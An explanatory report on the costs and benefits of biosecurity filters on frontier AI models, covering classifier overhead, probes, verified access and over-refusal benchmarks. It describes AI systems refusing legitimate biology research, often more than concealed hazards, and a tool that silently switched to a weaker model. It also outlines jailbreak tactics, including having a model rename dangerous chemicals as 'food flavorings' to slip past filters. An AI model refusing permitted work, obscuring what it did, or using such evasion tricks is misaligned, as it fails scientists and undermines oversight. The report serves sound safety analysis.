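# Costs and expected benefits of biosecurity safeguards on frontier AI models

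## What the safeguards are and how their costs and benefits are compared

Biosecurity safeguards on AI models are measures that developers take to keep their systems from helping anyone make a biological weapon. They matter most on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the best-known frontier models, train them to decline dangerous requests, run automated filters over conversations, close suspicious accounts and check the credentials of scientists who want fuller access. Filters use computing power and block some honest researchers, and waiting for better filters delays a model's release. The expected benefit to the public is a lower chance of a biological catastrophe. This benefit is hard to observe, because a year without an attack could mean that the safeguards prevented one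 or that nobody tried.

### Why biology is a special case

A pathogen that spreads from person to person can do harm far from where someone releases it, so the worst case in biology is worse than in most other kinds of misuse. Biological knowledge is also unusually hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* that the information behind a bioweapon is also behind an antidote or a vaccine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of work on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

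Specialists call such knowledge dual-use. The purpose of a request for it is often hard to tell from the wording. Anthropic warns that sophisticated adversaries know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a filter that caught only openly malicious requests would mostly catch careless people.

The possible adversaries range from non-state groups to governments. Several specialists who spoke to The Irish Times pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but the worry that AI tools might lower the barriers for such a group applies to biological weapons too. According to the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

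Experts disagree about how much an AI model would add to what such people can already do. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the US research organisation RAND, calls information from a model one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, produce and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and each stage has its own barriers. Nobody can test the whole pathway, because doing so would mean building a weapon. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk.

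### The layers

Developers combine several safeguards because each has known ways around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the company's cybersecurity layers as trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, and after-the-fact detection and disruption. Biology safeguards are largely similar but add a fallback model and a separate access route for vetted scientists.

In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and reward it for declining similar ones. This adds no separate system to run, but people can get around it with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or setting up a request so that the model answers what it would normally decline.

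Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check users' requests and the model's responses, and block whatever falls on the wrong side of a boundary. Anthropic trains its biology classifiers on data it derives from written rules about safeguarded and permitted content. It deliberately draws the boundary too wide, so the classifiers also block some requests that are very likely harmless, which form the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more legitimate ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the margin covered almost all of biology. The company narrowed it in August, mainly for health, clinical and educational questions, but continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026),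 the newer Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks.

When a biology classifier fires on Fable, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, and the user gets that model's answer. This fallback makes a block less of a loss for an honest scientist, but an attacker who triggers the filter also gets a response from Opus 5. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help synthesize existing weapons, so it gives that model its own protections.

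Account monitoring tracks a user's activity over time, so it can detect patterns that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of violations and to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described removing users who persistently try to jailbreak the model. Outsiders can rarely check what monitoring finds. In September 2026 Anthropic reported cases in which its systems could have aided the development of biological weapons, and Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the claim met some scepticism.

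Verified access loosens the other layers for people who have passed a check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model; Fable has the strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Applicants accept closer supervision in exchange. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

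### What triggers them

Developers reserve the strictest versions of these layers for models that cross a capability threshold, which each company defines and tests for itself.

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The "High" threshold triggered its strict biology safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level. Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025) reported that the company's main concern was "novice uplift". Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when using an AI model, compared with the internet and other existing tools. Novices are people with minimal scientific background. OpenAI first applied the High level in biology in July 2025, to its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) assigns GPT-6 Astra the framework's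 higher "Critical" level, but for cybersecurity rather than biology.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 as above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept its existing biological safeguards. The company's most capable models are no longer the only ones above CB-1. Opus 5 is above it, and Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as above it too.

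The doubt concerns the upper threshold, CB-2. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it found that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, highlights how heavily the later decision depended on labour-intensive evaluations. The verdict therefore involves a fair amount of expert judgement, even though it sounds like a simple measurement.

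A threshold can be used to decide whether strict safeguards apply, but not how strict they should be. A CB-1 rating doesn't measure how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them a filter would stop, or what a virologist loses when blocked. Deciding how strict to make the safeguards requires measuring their benefits and the losses they cause on the same scale.

### The two sums

The benefit of a safeguard over a year is a product of four terms:

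yearly benefit = added probability of catastrophe × damage × r × w

The added probability is the extra chance per year of a biological catastrophe if everyone had unrestricted access to the model, compared with if they had only the internet and other existing tools. Damage is the monetary loss from such a catastrophe, including a value for the lives lost. The stopping rate, r, is the share of serious misuse attempts that the safeguard stops, counting attempts to get past it. The exclusive share, w, is the share of the model's added risk that no unprotected model would supply anyway.

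The cost over the same year is a sum:

yearly cost = computing and staff + value of blocked legitimate work + value lost to delay

Spending on computing and staff covers the machines that run the filters and the people who design them, investigate accounts and vet applicants. The loss from blocked legitimate work is what honest users would have achieved with the full model, minus what they achieve with the fallback or other tools. The loss from delay is the good the model would have done in the weeks or months its developer held it back to prepare the safeguards.

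Under expected-value accounting, a safeguard is worth having if its expected benefit exceeds its total cost. This method treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain, smaller loss with the same expected value. Someone who gives extra weight to disasters from which a society might not recover would accept higher costs than this method justifies.

### Why the baseline is not zero risk

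A safeguard should be credited only with the part of the risk of biological attack that it removes. An unfiltered model would not necessarily lead to disaster, and a filter does not eliminate the risk. State weapons programmes and textbooks existed before these models, and people whom one model turns away can try another. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and close to trivial.

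The terms r and w correct for this. If the developer released the model without safeguards, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be the background risk plus the added probability, p. With safeguards, two parts of p remain: p × (1 − w), which unprotected models supply anyway, and p × w × (1 − r), which only this model could supply and which attackers obtain by getting past the safeguards. Subtracting both from p leaves p × r × w, the reduction in risk due to the safeguards. If either r or w is close to zero, so is the benefit, even if p is large.

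Anthropic justifies strong filters by describing the uplift from Fable 5 as capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". If that is true, w is high. RAND's findings on open-weight models suggest that w is lower, at least for the kinds of help that those models can already give.

Multiplying an average r by an average w can overstate the benefit of safeguards, because the attackers who are best at getting past filters may also have the most to gain from a frontier model. In Guerra's view, model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state that has a weapons programme. Suppose that open-weight models already give a novice most of what he could use, while only the best models add anything for a well-funded team. Then w is high where r is low, and vice versa. It is safer to calculate r times w for each type of attacker and add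 up the results.

The expected benefit of an AI safeguard depends partly on defences outside the AI companies. RAND's strategy against a pandemic-scale attack also includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, early detection, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace its source. The better these defences work, the smaller p becomes, and the less risk a chatbot filter can remove.

Costs should also be measured against a realistic alternative. Anthropic defends the very broad classifier it put on Fable 5 at launch by pointing out that the other option was to hold the model back for "weeks or months" until a narrower filter was ready. Counting the biology work the filter blocked, but not the delay it spared everyone else, would make it look worse than it was.

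### Who pays and who benefits

Developers pay for the computing and staff that safeguards require. Blocked work mostly affects scientists, clinicians and students, and Anthropic acknowledges it knew its launch settings would frustrate them. Delaying a release affects the developer's revenue and every user waiting for the model.

The safeguards benefit the public at large, including people who have never used an AI model. They also benefit scientists. Relman warns that a single disaster would destroy trust in science and medicine, which would take years to recover.

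A developer that considered only its own finances would spend too little on safeguards, because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others. It might also choose a crude filter that blocks too many biologists, because it would lose at most a customer for each researcher it blocked, while patients and other scientists would lose the benefits of the research.

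## What it costs to run the filters

A classifier costs money to run because it is itself a language model and has to process the same text as the model it protects. The computing bill grows with the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models break text into. A developer that screens every conversation pays for the text once at the main model's rate and again at the classifier's rate. The classifier's part of the bill is the inference overhead, which developers express as a percentage of the cost of answering without safeguards. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking everything with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost.

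### The first generation

Anthropic's first published design cost much less than that, but it still added 23.7% to the cost of inference. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The output classifier scored the answer token by token, so it could cut off a dangerous reply partway through. The team trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so the input classifier processed roughly 97% of the tokens that the two classifiers handled.

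The team estimated that figure by multiplying average token counts by Anthropic's list price for each model, so the company's actual cost would differ if list prices don't closely reflect what the models cost to run.

The classifiers also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that the increase was not statistically significant. Both numbers come from a filter for chemical weapons, not biology. When the researchers trained classifiers on a different, broader set of rules about weapons, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. A filter's refusal rate evidently depends a great deal on what its rules cover.

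Smaller classifiers are cheaper to run, but Sharma and colleagues tried five sizes and found that the larger ones stopped more attacks. At a fixed level of robustness, the larger ones also generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. Shrinking the classifier would thus have lowered Anthropic's computing bill but put the public at more risk or blocked more of chemists' harmless questions. Later designs kept a capable classifier and ran it less often.

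### Screening in two stages

In a two-stage system, a cheap filter checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as:

total cost = cost of cheap filter + f × cost of expensive filter

Here f is the share of harmless traffic that the cheap filter passes on. Harmful traffic is left out because it is assumed to be a negligible part of the total. The cheap filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since a false alarm at this stage leads to another check, not a refusal.

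The cheap filter's cost matters a lot because it runs on all traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried using a small language model as this filter, about a third of the size of the expensive classifier. The small model sent only around 10% of traffic on to the expensive classifier, yet it accounted for about 77% of the system's cost.

They then replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate results called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from examples and adds up the results. A high total means the text resembles the harmful examples. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and addition. The researchers compared a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, with a separate classifier the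 size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while the classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's. Including the probe's score improves accuracy because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

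The larger classifier, an exchange classifier, evaluates the answer together with the prompt, while the 2025 pair screened answers without the prompt. Attackers had learned to make the model rename dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Taken alone, the switch to an exchange classifier made screening more expensive, because a Haiku-sized model now had to process answers that a smaller model had handled before.

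Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems, setting the computing cost of their version of the older design at 100:

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade (small language model, then exchange classifier) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
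| Production grade (probe, then probe and exchange classifier together) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The "40x" cost reduction in the paper's abstract compares the production-grade system with the exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5 is about 43). Compared with the last generation, a more natural baseline, the reduction is about 29-fold. The probe accounts for only part of this, because newer models and a more efficient pipeline had already made the exchange classifier about three times cheaper.

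The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old overhead, not of the total inference cost. If the old overhead was 23.7%, the new one is 0.035 × 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The two figures needn't match exactly, because the last-generation system in the 2026 comparison used a smaller output classifier than the one used when the 23.7% was measured. The two-stage formula gives a similar answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use illustrative overheads of 0.1% for a probe and 25% for a large separate classifier. With 5.5% of traffic passed on to the classifier, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%.

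If a developer widened its rules so that the probe passed on 20% of traffic, the cost would go back up, to 5.1% by the same formula.

The improvement in refusals is less impressive than the improvement in cost. The new refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the last-generation system's rate of 0.073% on production queries in the four-way comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Both intermediate systems in the four-way comparison refused less than the final one. These rates are averages over all users, and a biologist would meet far more refusals than the average user.

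Google DeepMind's results make it less likely that the savings are unique to Anthropic. Kramár and colleagues built probes that performed about as well as a full Gemini model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tried using a probe to classify the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. This combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at around a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google now uses probes to detect misuse in Gemini. The study tested requests for help with cyberattacks, so it is better evidence about the cost of probes than about their accuracy on requests involving pathogens.

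### The bill in dollars

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a higher figure than the company's researchers. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the classifiers are "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models and that they cut into Anthropic's margins. He doesn't specify the models or the version of the classifiers. Some of the gap may arise because the same classifier makes up a larger share of the cost of running a cheaper model, and the 1% figure is for Opus 4.0, one of Anthropic's more expensive models. Older classifiers that were still running could also explain it. Until a developer publishes its actual spending, 1% to 5% seems a fair range.

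Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on inference before it adds any filters. This is a round number for illustration, and the results scale in proportion. At the first generation's 23.7%, the filters would cost $2.37 billion a year. At 5% they would cost $500 million, and at 1% they would cost $100 million. (Amodei's 5% is a share of the total including the classifiers, which makes the overhead closer to 5.3%, or about $530 million.)

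These costs affect whether companies keep their safeguards. Amodei worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove their classifiers to cut costs, since nothing requires them to keep the classifiers. The temptation is much weaker at a 1% overhead than at 23.7%, because the company in the example would be risking its reputation to save $100 million instead of $2.37 billion.

### What the percentage leaves out

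The overhead covers only the machines that run the filters. Developers also have to pay people to build, test and monitor the filters, and most of that spending doesn't grow with the number of users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, who worked on probes, classifiers, red-teaming, monitoring, infrastructure and management. If each had spent a full year on it, at an assumed $500,000 per person, the cost would have been $14.5 million. That is surely too high for this project, because some authors are senior managers with other duties, but it excludes the staff who investigate accounts and vet scientists. A 1% overhead on inference would cost $14.5 million a year only if a developer spent $1.45 billion a year on inference.

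Red-teaming, in which people try to break the filters so that the developer can fix them, is cheaper than it sounds. The production-grade system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of it, and no participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. At an assumed $200 an hour, that time would be worth about $350,000. Anthropic instead paid by results, with a maximum bounty of $35,000 in its later campaigns. In a public test of the earlier system in February 2025, outsiders put in about 3,700 hours, most of them unpaid, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to four successful participants.

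The developer has to keep paying for such tests. A probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so each new model needs a new probe, and the developer then has to test the whole system again. Training a probe is usually cheap, but Kramár and colleagues found that training on long documents cost more than ten times as much, and they designed their probes partly to avoid it. Testing also has to include the surrounding software. When outsiders red-teamed an early prototype, Sharma and colleagues discovered an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so dangerous text could still get out even though the classifier had worked.

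The cost of human review is harder to estimate because it depends on how many flagged conversations a developer examines. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a billion queries produce 500,000 blocks. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working full time for a year. Most of those blocks will be false alarms, so a developer has good reason to review only accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly. That would cost far less, but it might miss a careful attacker who triggers the filter once.

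Review also requires keeping the conversations for a while, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Storing them is probably a small expense. Retention is likely to be a bigger problem for customers with confidential data, such as drug companies and hospitals, who must accept it or use a different model.

Filters can also slow answers down. A small classifier that checks the prompt need not add a delay, because it can run alongside the main model. Two-stage systems do add one, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, but only for the small share of prompts that go to the larger classifier. Delay is harder to avoid when checking the answer, because a separate classifier always runs at least one step behind the text, whereas a probe keeps pace with it. Avoiding delay can also reduce accuracy, a loss that computing costs don't include. Sharma and colleagues accepted a less accurate design for their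 output classifier because it made it simpler to show users the answer as the model wrote it.

### Whether a smaller developer can buy this cheaply

A company with a modest budget could download a free classifier instead of paying to develop one. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, tested six free classifiers. It used 40 routine research tasks and 33 dangerous ones, including disguised pathogen genomes and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders.

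Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but refused 55% of the legitimate work. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate work but caught only 9% of the threats. Shieldstral, a new classifier from the French company Mistral, gives each request a danger score and lets the developer choose the cut-off. No cut-off helped much, because Shieldstral on average scored the routine tasks as more dangerous than the threats. At the strictest cut-off, it caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the routine tasks.

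The reasons for the refusals are a more serious problem than the number of them. Llama Guard's category for indiscriminate weapons, which covers biology, fired 34 times on legitimate research and three times on real threats. Most of the threats Llama Guard caught were flagged under a category for abuse of computer code, apparently because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. Several classifiers refused tasks that mentioned malaria, Ebola or *Salmonella*, even when the work was plainly defensive. An attacker could get past such a filter by leaving out the name of the disease.

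The test has limits, some of which LatchBio points out. It used only 73 tasks and examined only input filters, which are one layer of a full system. Most of the classifiers were built to catch many kinds of harm and had no special training in biology. The threats were also deliberately well hidden, so a classifier that failed here might still stop a novice who asked openly for a weapon. Even so, two of the six classifiers received written instructions to look for biosecurity risks, and neither caught more than about a quarter of the threats.

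Training a purpose-built filter is a more promising route. Anthropic has published its general method, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their experimental classifiers on only about 70,000 prompts, all written by AI models. A small developer that runs its own model can read the activations and add a probe for almost nothing. It would have to spend more on the expertise to write good rules about biology and on testing whether the filter works. For a company that spends $20 million a year on inference, a 1% overhead is $200,000, less than the value of the red-teaming hours that went into Anthropic's system.

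## How often legitimate biology is blocked

The production-grade classifiers that Anthropic described in 2026 refuse about 0.05% of queries. This average is a poor guide to how often they block biologists' queries, because biologists may send only a small share of the traffic. If biology research made up 0.1% of queries, and a filter blocked half of it and nothing else, the overall refusal rate would still be 0.05%.

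### What a low average can hide

Over-refusal means blocking or declining a legitimate request. If a filter refuses nobody outside biology, then:

refusal rate for biologists = overall refusal rate ÷ biology's share of queries

The table applies this to an overall rate of 0.05%.

| Biology research as a share of queries | Highest possible refusal rate for biologists |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
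| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% |

The real rate would be lower, since some refusals go to other users. But unless biologists are a fairly large share of users, many of their requests could be blocked even though the average is low.

The overall refusal rate can also fall because blocked users leave. If half the biologists in the example moved to another tool, the rate would drop to about 0.025%, although the filter would still block half of the remaining biologists' requests.

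Two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from July 2026 measure over-refusal in biology by counting how many biology requests models refuse. Their results seem to contradict each other.

### Research tasks with data files

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by opening files and running software, on 107 research tasks written by fourteen specialists. The 61 Routine tasks are legitimate analyses adapted from published research, and each comes with a reference to a study in which it would have been useful. The 46 Red-Team tasks are invented requests that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file.

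In one Routine task, the user names a cobra toxin, supplies its structure, and asks for small proteins that would bind to it, as someone developing an antivenom might. In one Red-Team task, the user asks how to produce and purify a protein without mentioning that it is a toxin, so the agent has to examine the attached sequence to find out.

The team tested 16 configurations, each combining a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with the software that lets it use tools. Every configuration attempted every task three times, for 5,136 runs. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks, and Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration refused legitimate work more often than concealed hazards. The true rates may be slightly higher, because about 10% of runs produced no usable result and the researchers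 counted those as not blocked.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which acted before the model reasoned about the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model declined only another 4%. Retraining GPT-5.5 to refuse less often would therefore have helped biologists very little unless OpenAI also changed the filter.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to the wording of a request. The Routine tasks contain many terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", and the gap between refusals of Routine and Red-Team tasks widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3. (Biosafety levels describe how strictly a laboratory must contain a microbe, with 4 the strictest.) The paper also cites a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across configurations. This correlation is weaker evidence because a cautious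 company's models would probably refuse more of both kinds of task however its filter worked. Half of the configurations also used models from one company, Anthropic.

The gap comes partly from the test's design, because the specialists wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious trigger words, while many of the Routine tasks contain them. Someone who studies yeast or crop genetics would presumably meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest. The researchers treat the refusal rate as a measure of strictness and don't claim that an ideal system would accept every Routine task. They point out that a developer who refuses these tasks is being stricter than the journals that published the research.

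The team also asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe, without carrying it out. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself then rejected 20% of the Routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work. Asking GPT-5.5 to judge safety made it reject far more legitimate science, with only a small gain in catching hazards. The researchers are more hopeful about this approach, but they call the estimates preliminary because so few requests got past the filters.

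Many of the people behind the benchmark have a stake in looser filters. Half of the paper's 16 authors work at LatchBio or American Wetware. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses AI for bioengineering, describes his daily experience with frontier models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Their stake may have influenced which tasks they considered routine, but it doesn't invalidate the counts.

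### Single questions

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, found much less over-refusal. Most of them work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts and sorted them by how widely a model should share the answer. They judged that a model should refuse 249 of the prompts for all ordinary users, because the information could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should discuss with vetted scientists but not with the general public. The remaining 144 are benign, and a model should answer them for anyone.

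The researchers sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, as a single message without tools or files. Three smaller models voted on whether each response contained what the user had asked for. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts.

The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the benign prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while other Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives the lowest score as 75% and calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode" for most generally available models.

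These scores are also averages across themes. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of the benign prompts, or about 34 of the 144. For both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the refusals clustered in themes close to dangerous knowledge, such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons. These themes make up 10 of the 24 in the benign set. If the prompts were spread evenly over the themes, about 60 would fall in these 10, and if all of Sonnet 4.6's refusals were among them, it would have refused more than half. A virology student would therefore be refused much more often than a plant biology student.

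Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Refusing conceptual questions probably affects teachers and students more than laboratory scientists, who need practical instructions more.

### Why the results differ

Several models appear in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. GPT-5.5 answered roughly 98% or more of BioTIER's benign questions, but it or its filter refused 44% of the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal.

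A more important reason is that the two groups disagree about whom a model should help. BioTIER's 149 dual-use prompts cover routine work for virologists, such as general methods for engineering viruses, ways to measure how much of a pathogen a sample contains, and passaging (growing a microbe through repeated generations). Marshall and colleagues nevertheless count a refusal as correct, because they assume the user is an unvetted member of the public. In BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues count work from published papers as legitimate. Refusing an unverified virologist can therefore improve a model's BioTIER score and worsen its result on BioSecBench-Refusal.

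In BioTIER's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous and dual-use prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026, as refusals by Google's filter replaced refusals by the model. Its score on the benign prompts hardly changed. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful. That may be true for a student, but the extra refusals were spread broadly across the dangerous and dual-use themes, so a virologist without verified access probably lost a lot of useful help.

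BioTIER's benign prompts are also easier to recognise as benign, because they are on average shorter and more conceptual than the prompts that models should refuse. Many of the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal contain the technical vocabulary of risky research, and professionals' requests are likely to look more like these tasks.

Agents also give a filter more chances to intervene, because one refusal partway through can ruin the whole task. If a filter has an independent chance q of blocking each step, the chance that it blocks a task with n steps is:

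1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each step had a 2% chance of being refused, a 30-step task would fail about 45% of the time. This is close to GPT-5.5's result, but probably by coincidence, because most of the refusals came before the agent had started reasoning. The wording of the initial request therefore seems to matter more than the number of steps.

BioTIER is therefore the better guide to how often models refuse students and the general public, and BioSecBench-Refusal is the better guide for professionals who give an agent real data. Neither gives the refusal rate for biologists as a whole, because the tasks weren't chosen to match the mix of work that biologists do.

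### Comparing strict and permissive models

A third benchmark, *RefusalBench* (2026), tests 19 frontier models on prompts derived from public databases, covering harmless human drug targets and targets linked to pathogens. It addresses whether a refusal rate is enough to describe how safely a model behaves, and uses a statistic called Youden's J to measure how well a model separates the categories. For two categories, it is:

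J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, whether it refuses everything or nothing.

Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same J on BioTIER when the dual-use prompts are counted as dangerous. Sonnet refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts and 23.7% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.73. Gemini refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts in July and almost none of the benign ones, so its J is a little over 0.7. A ranking by refusals of dangerous prompts alone would put Sonnet far ahead. Nearly every configuration tested on BioSecBench-Refusal would have a negative J, because it refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

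J has a serious drawback for comparing costs and benefits because it weights the two error rates equally. Helping one serious attacker could do far more harm than refusing one student, but a popular model receives many more questions from students than from attackers. The right weights depend on how many people of each kind use the model and how much harm each error does.

Refusal counts also don't measure the quality of the answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses BioTIER's prompts, counts any response that addresses the request as a non-refusal, even if it is incomplete or wrong. A vague answer on a benign topic therefore still counts as a non-refusal, although it also leaves a scientist without the help they needed. The report also warns that a high refusal rate "does not speak to the cost of refusing legitimate biology requests".

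### Claude Fable 5

BioSecBench-Refusal did not include Claude Fable 5, which had perhaps the broadest biology filter of any major model in 2026. When Fable 5 launched in June, it blocked almost all biology queries, but pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic promoted it for drug discovery and scientific research. The article also reported that AI researchers objected when they learned that the model rerouted biology and chemistry questions to an older one.

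Anthropic estimates that requests to Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the production-grade classifiers refused. It also covers sessions on all subjects. If biology accounted for 4% of sessions, every one of them could have fallen back and the overall rate could still have been under 5%. The classifiers also screened for cybersecurity, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, so biology did not cause all the fallbacks.

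What happened after a block depended on how the scientist was using the model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps automatically passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, the user got only a refusal unless the developer had switched on a fallback. A laboratory that had built its own tools on Fable 5 could therefore get no answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did use the fallback but recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a scientist who didn't check the log could mistake the weaker model's work for Fable 5's.

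The filter affected people outside research. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. This is an opinion piece by a critic of Anthropic, but the complaint is consistent with the company's 7 August revision, which mainly unblocked health and educational questions.

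Anthropic rewrote the rules that define safeguarded content, describing benign uses in more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

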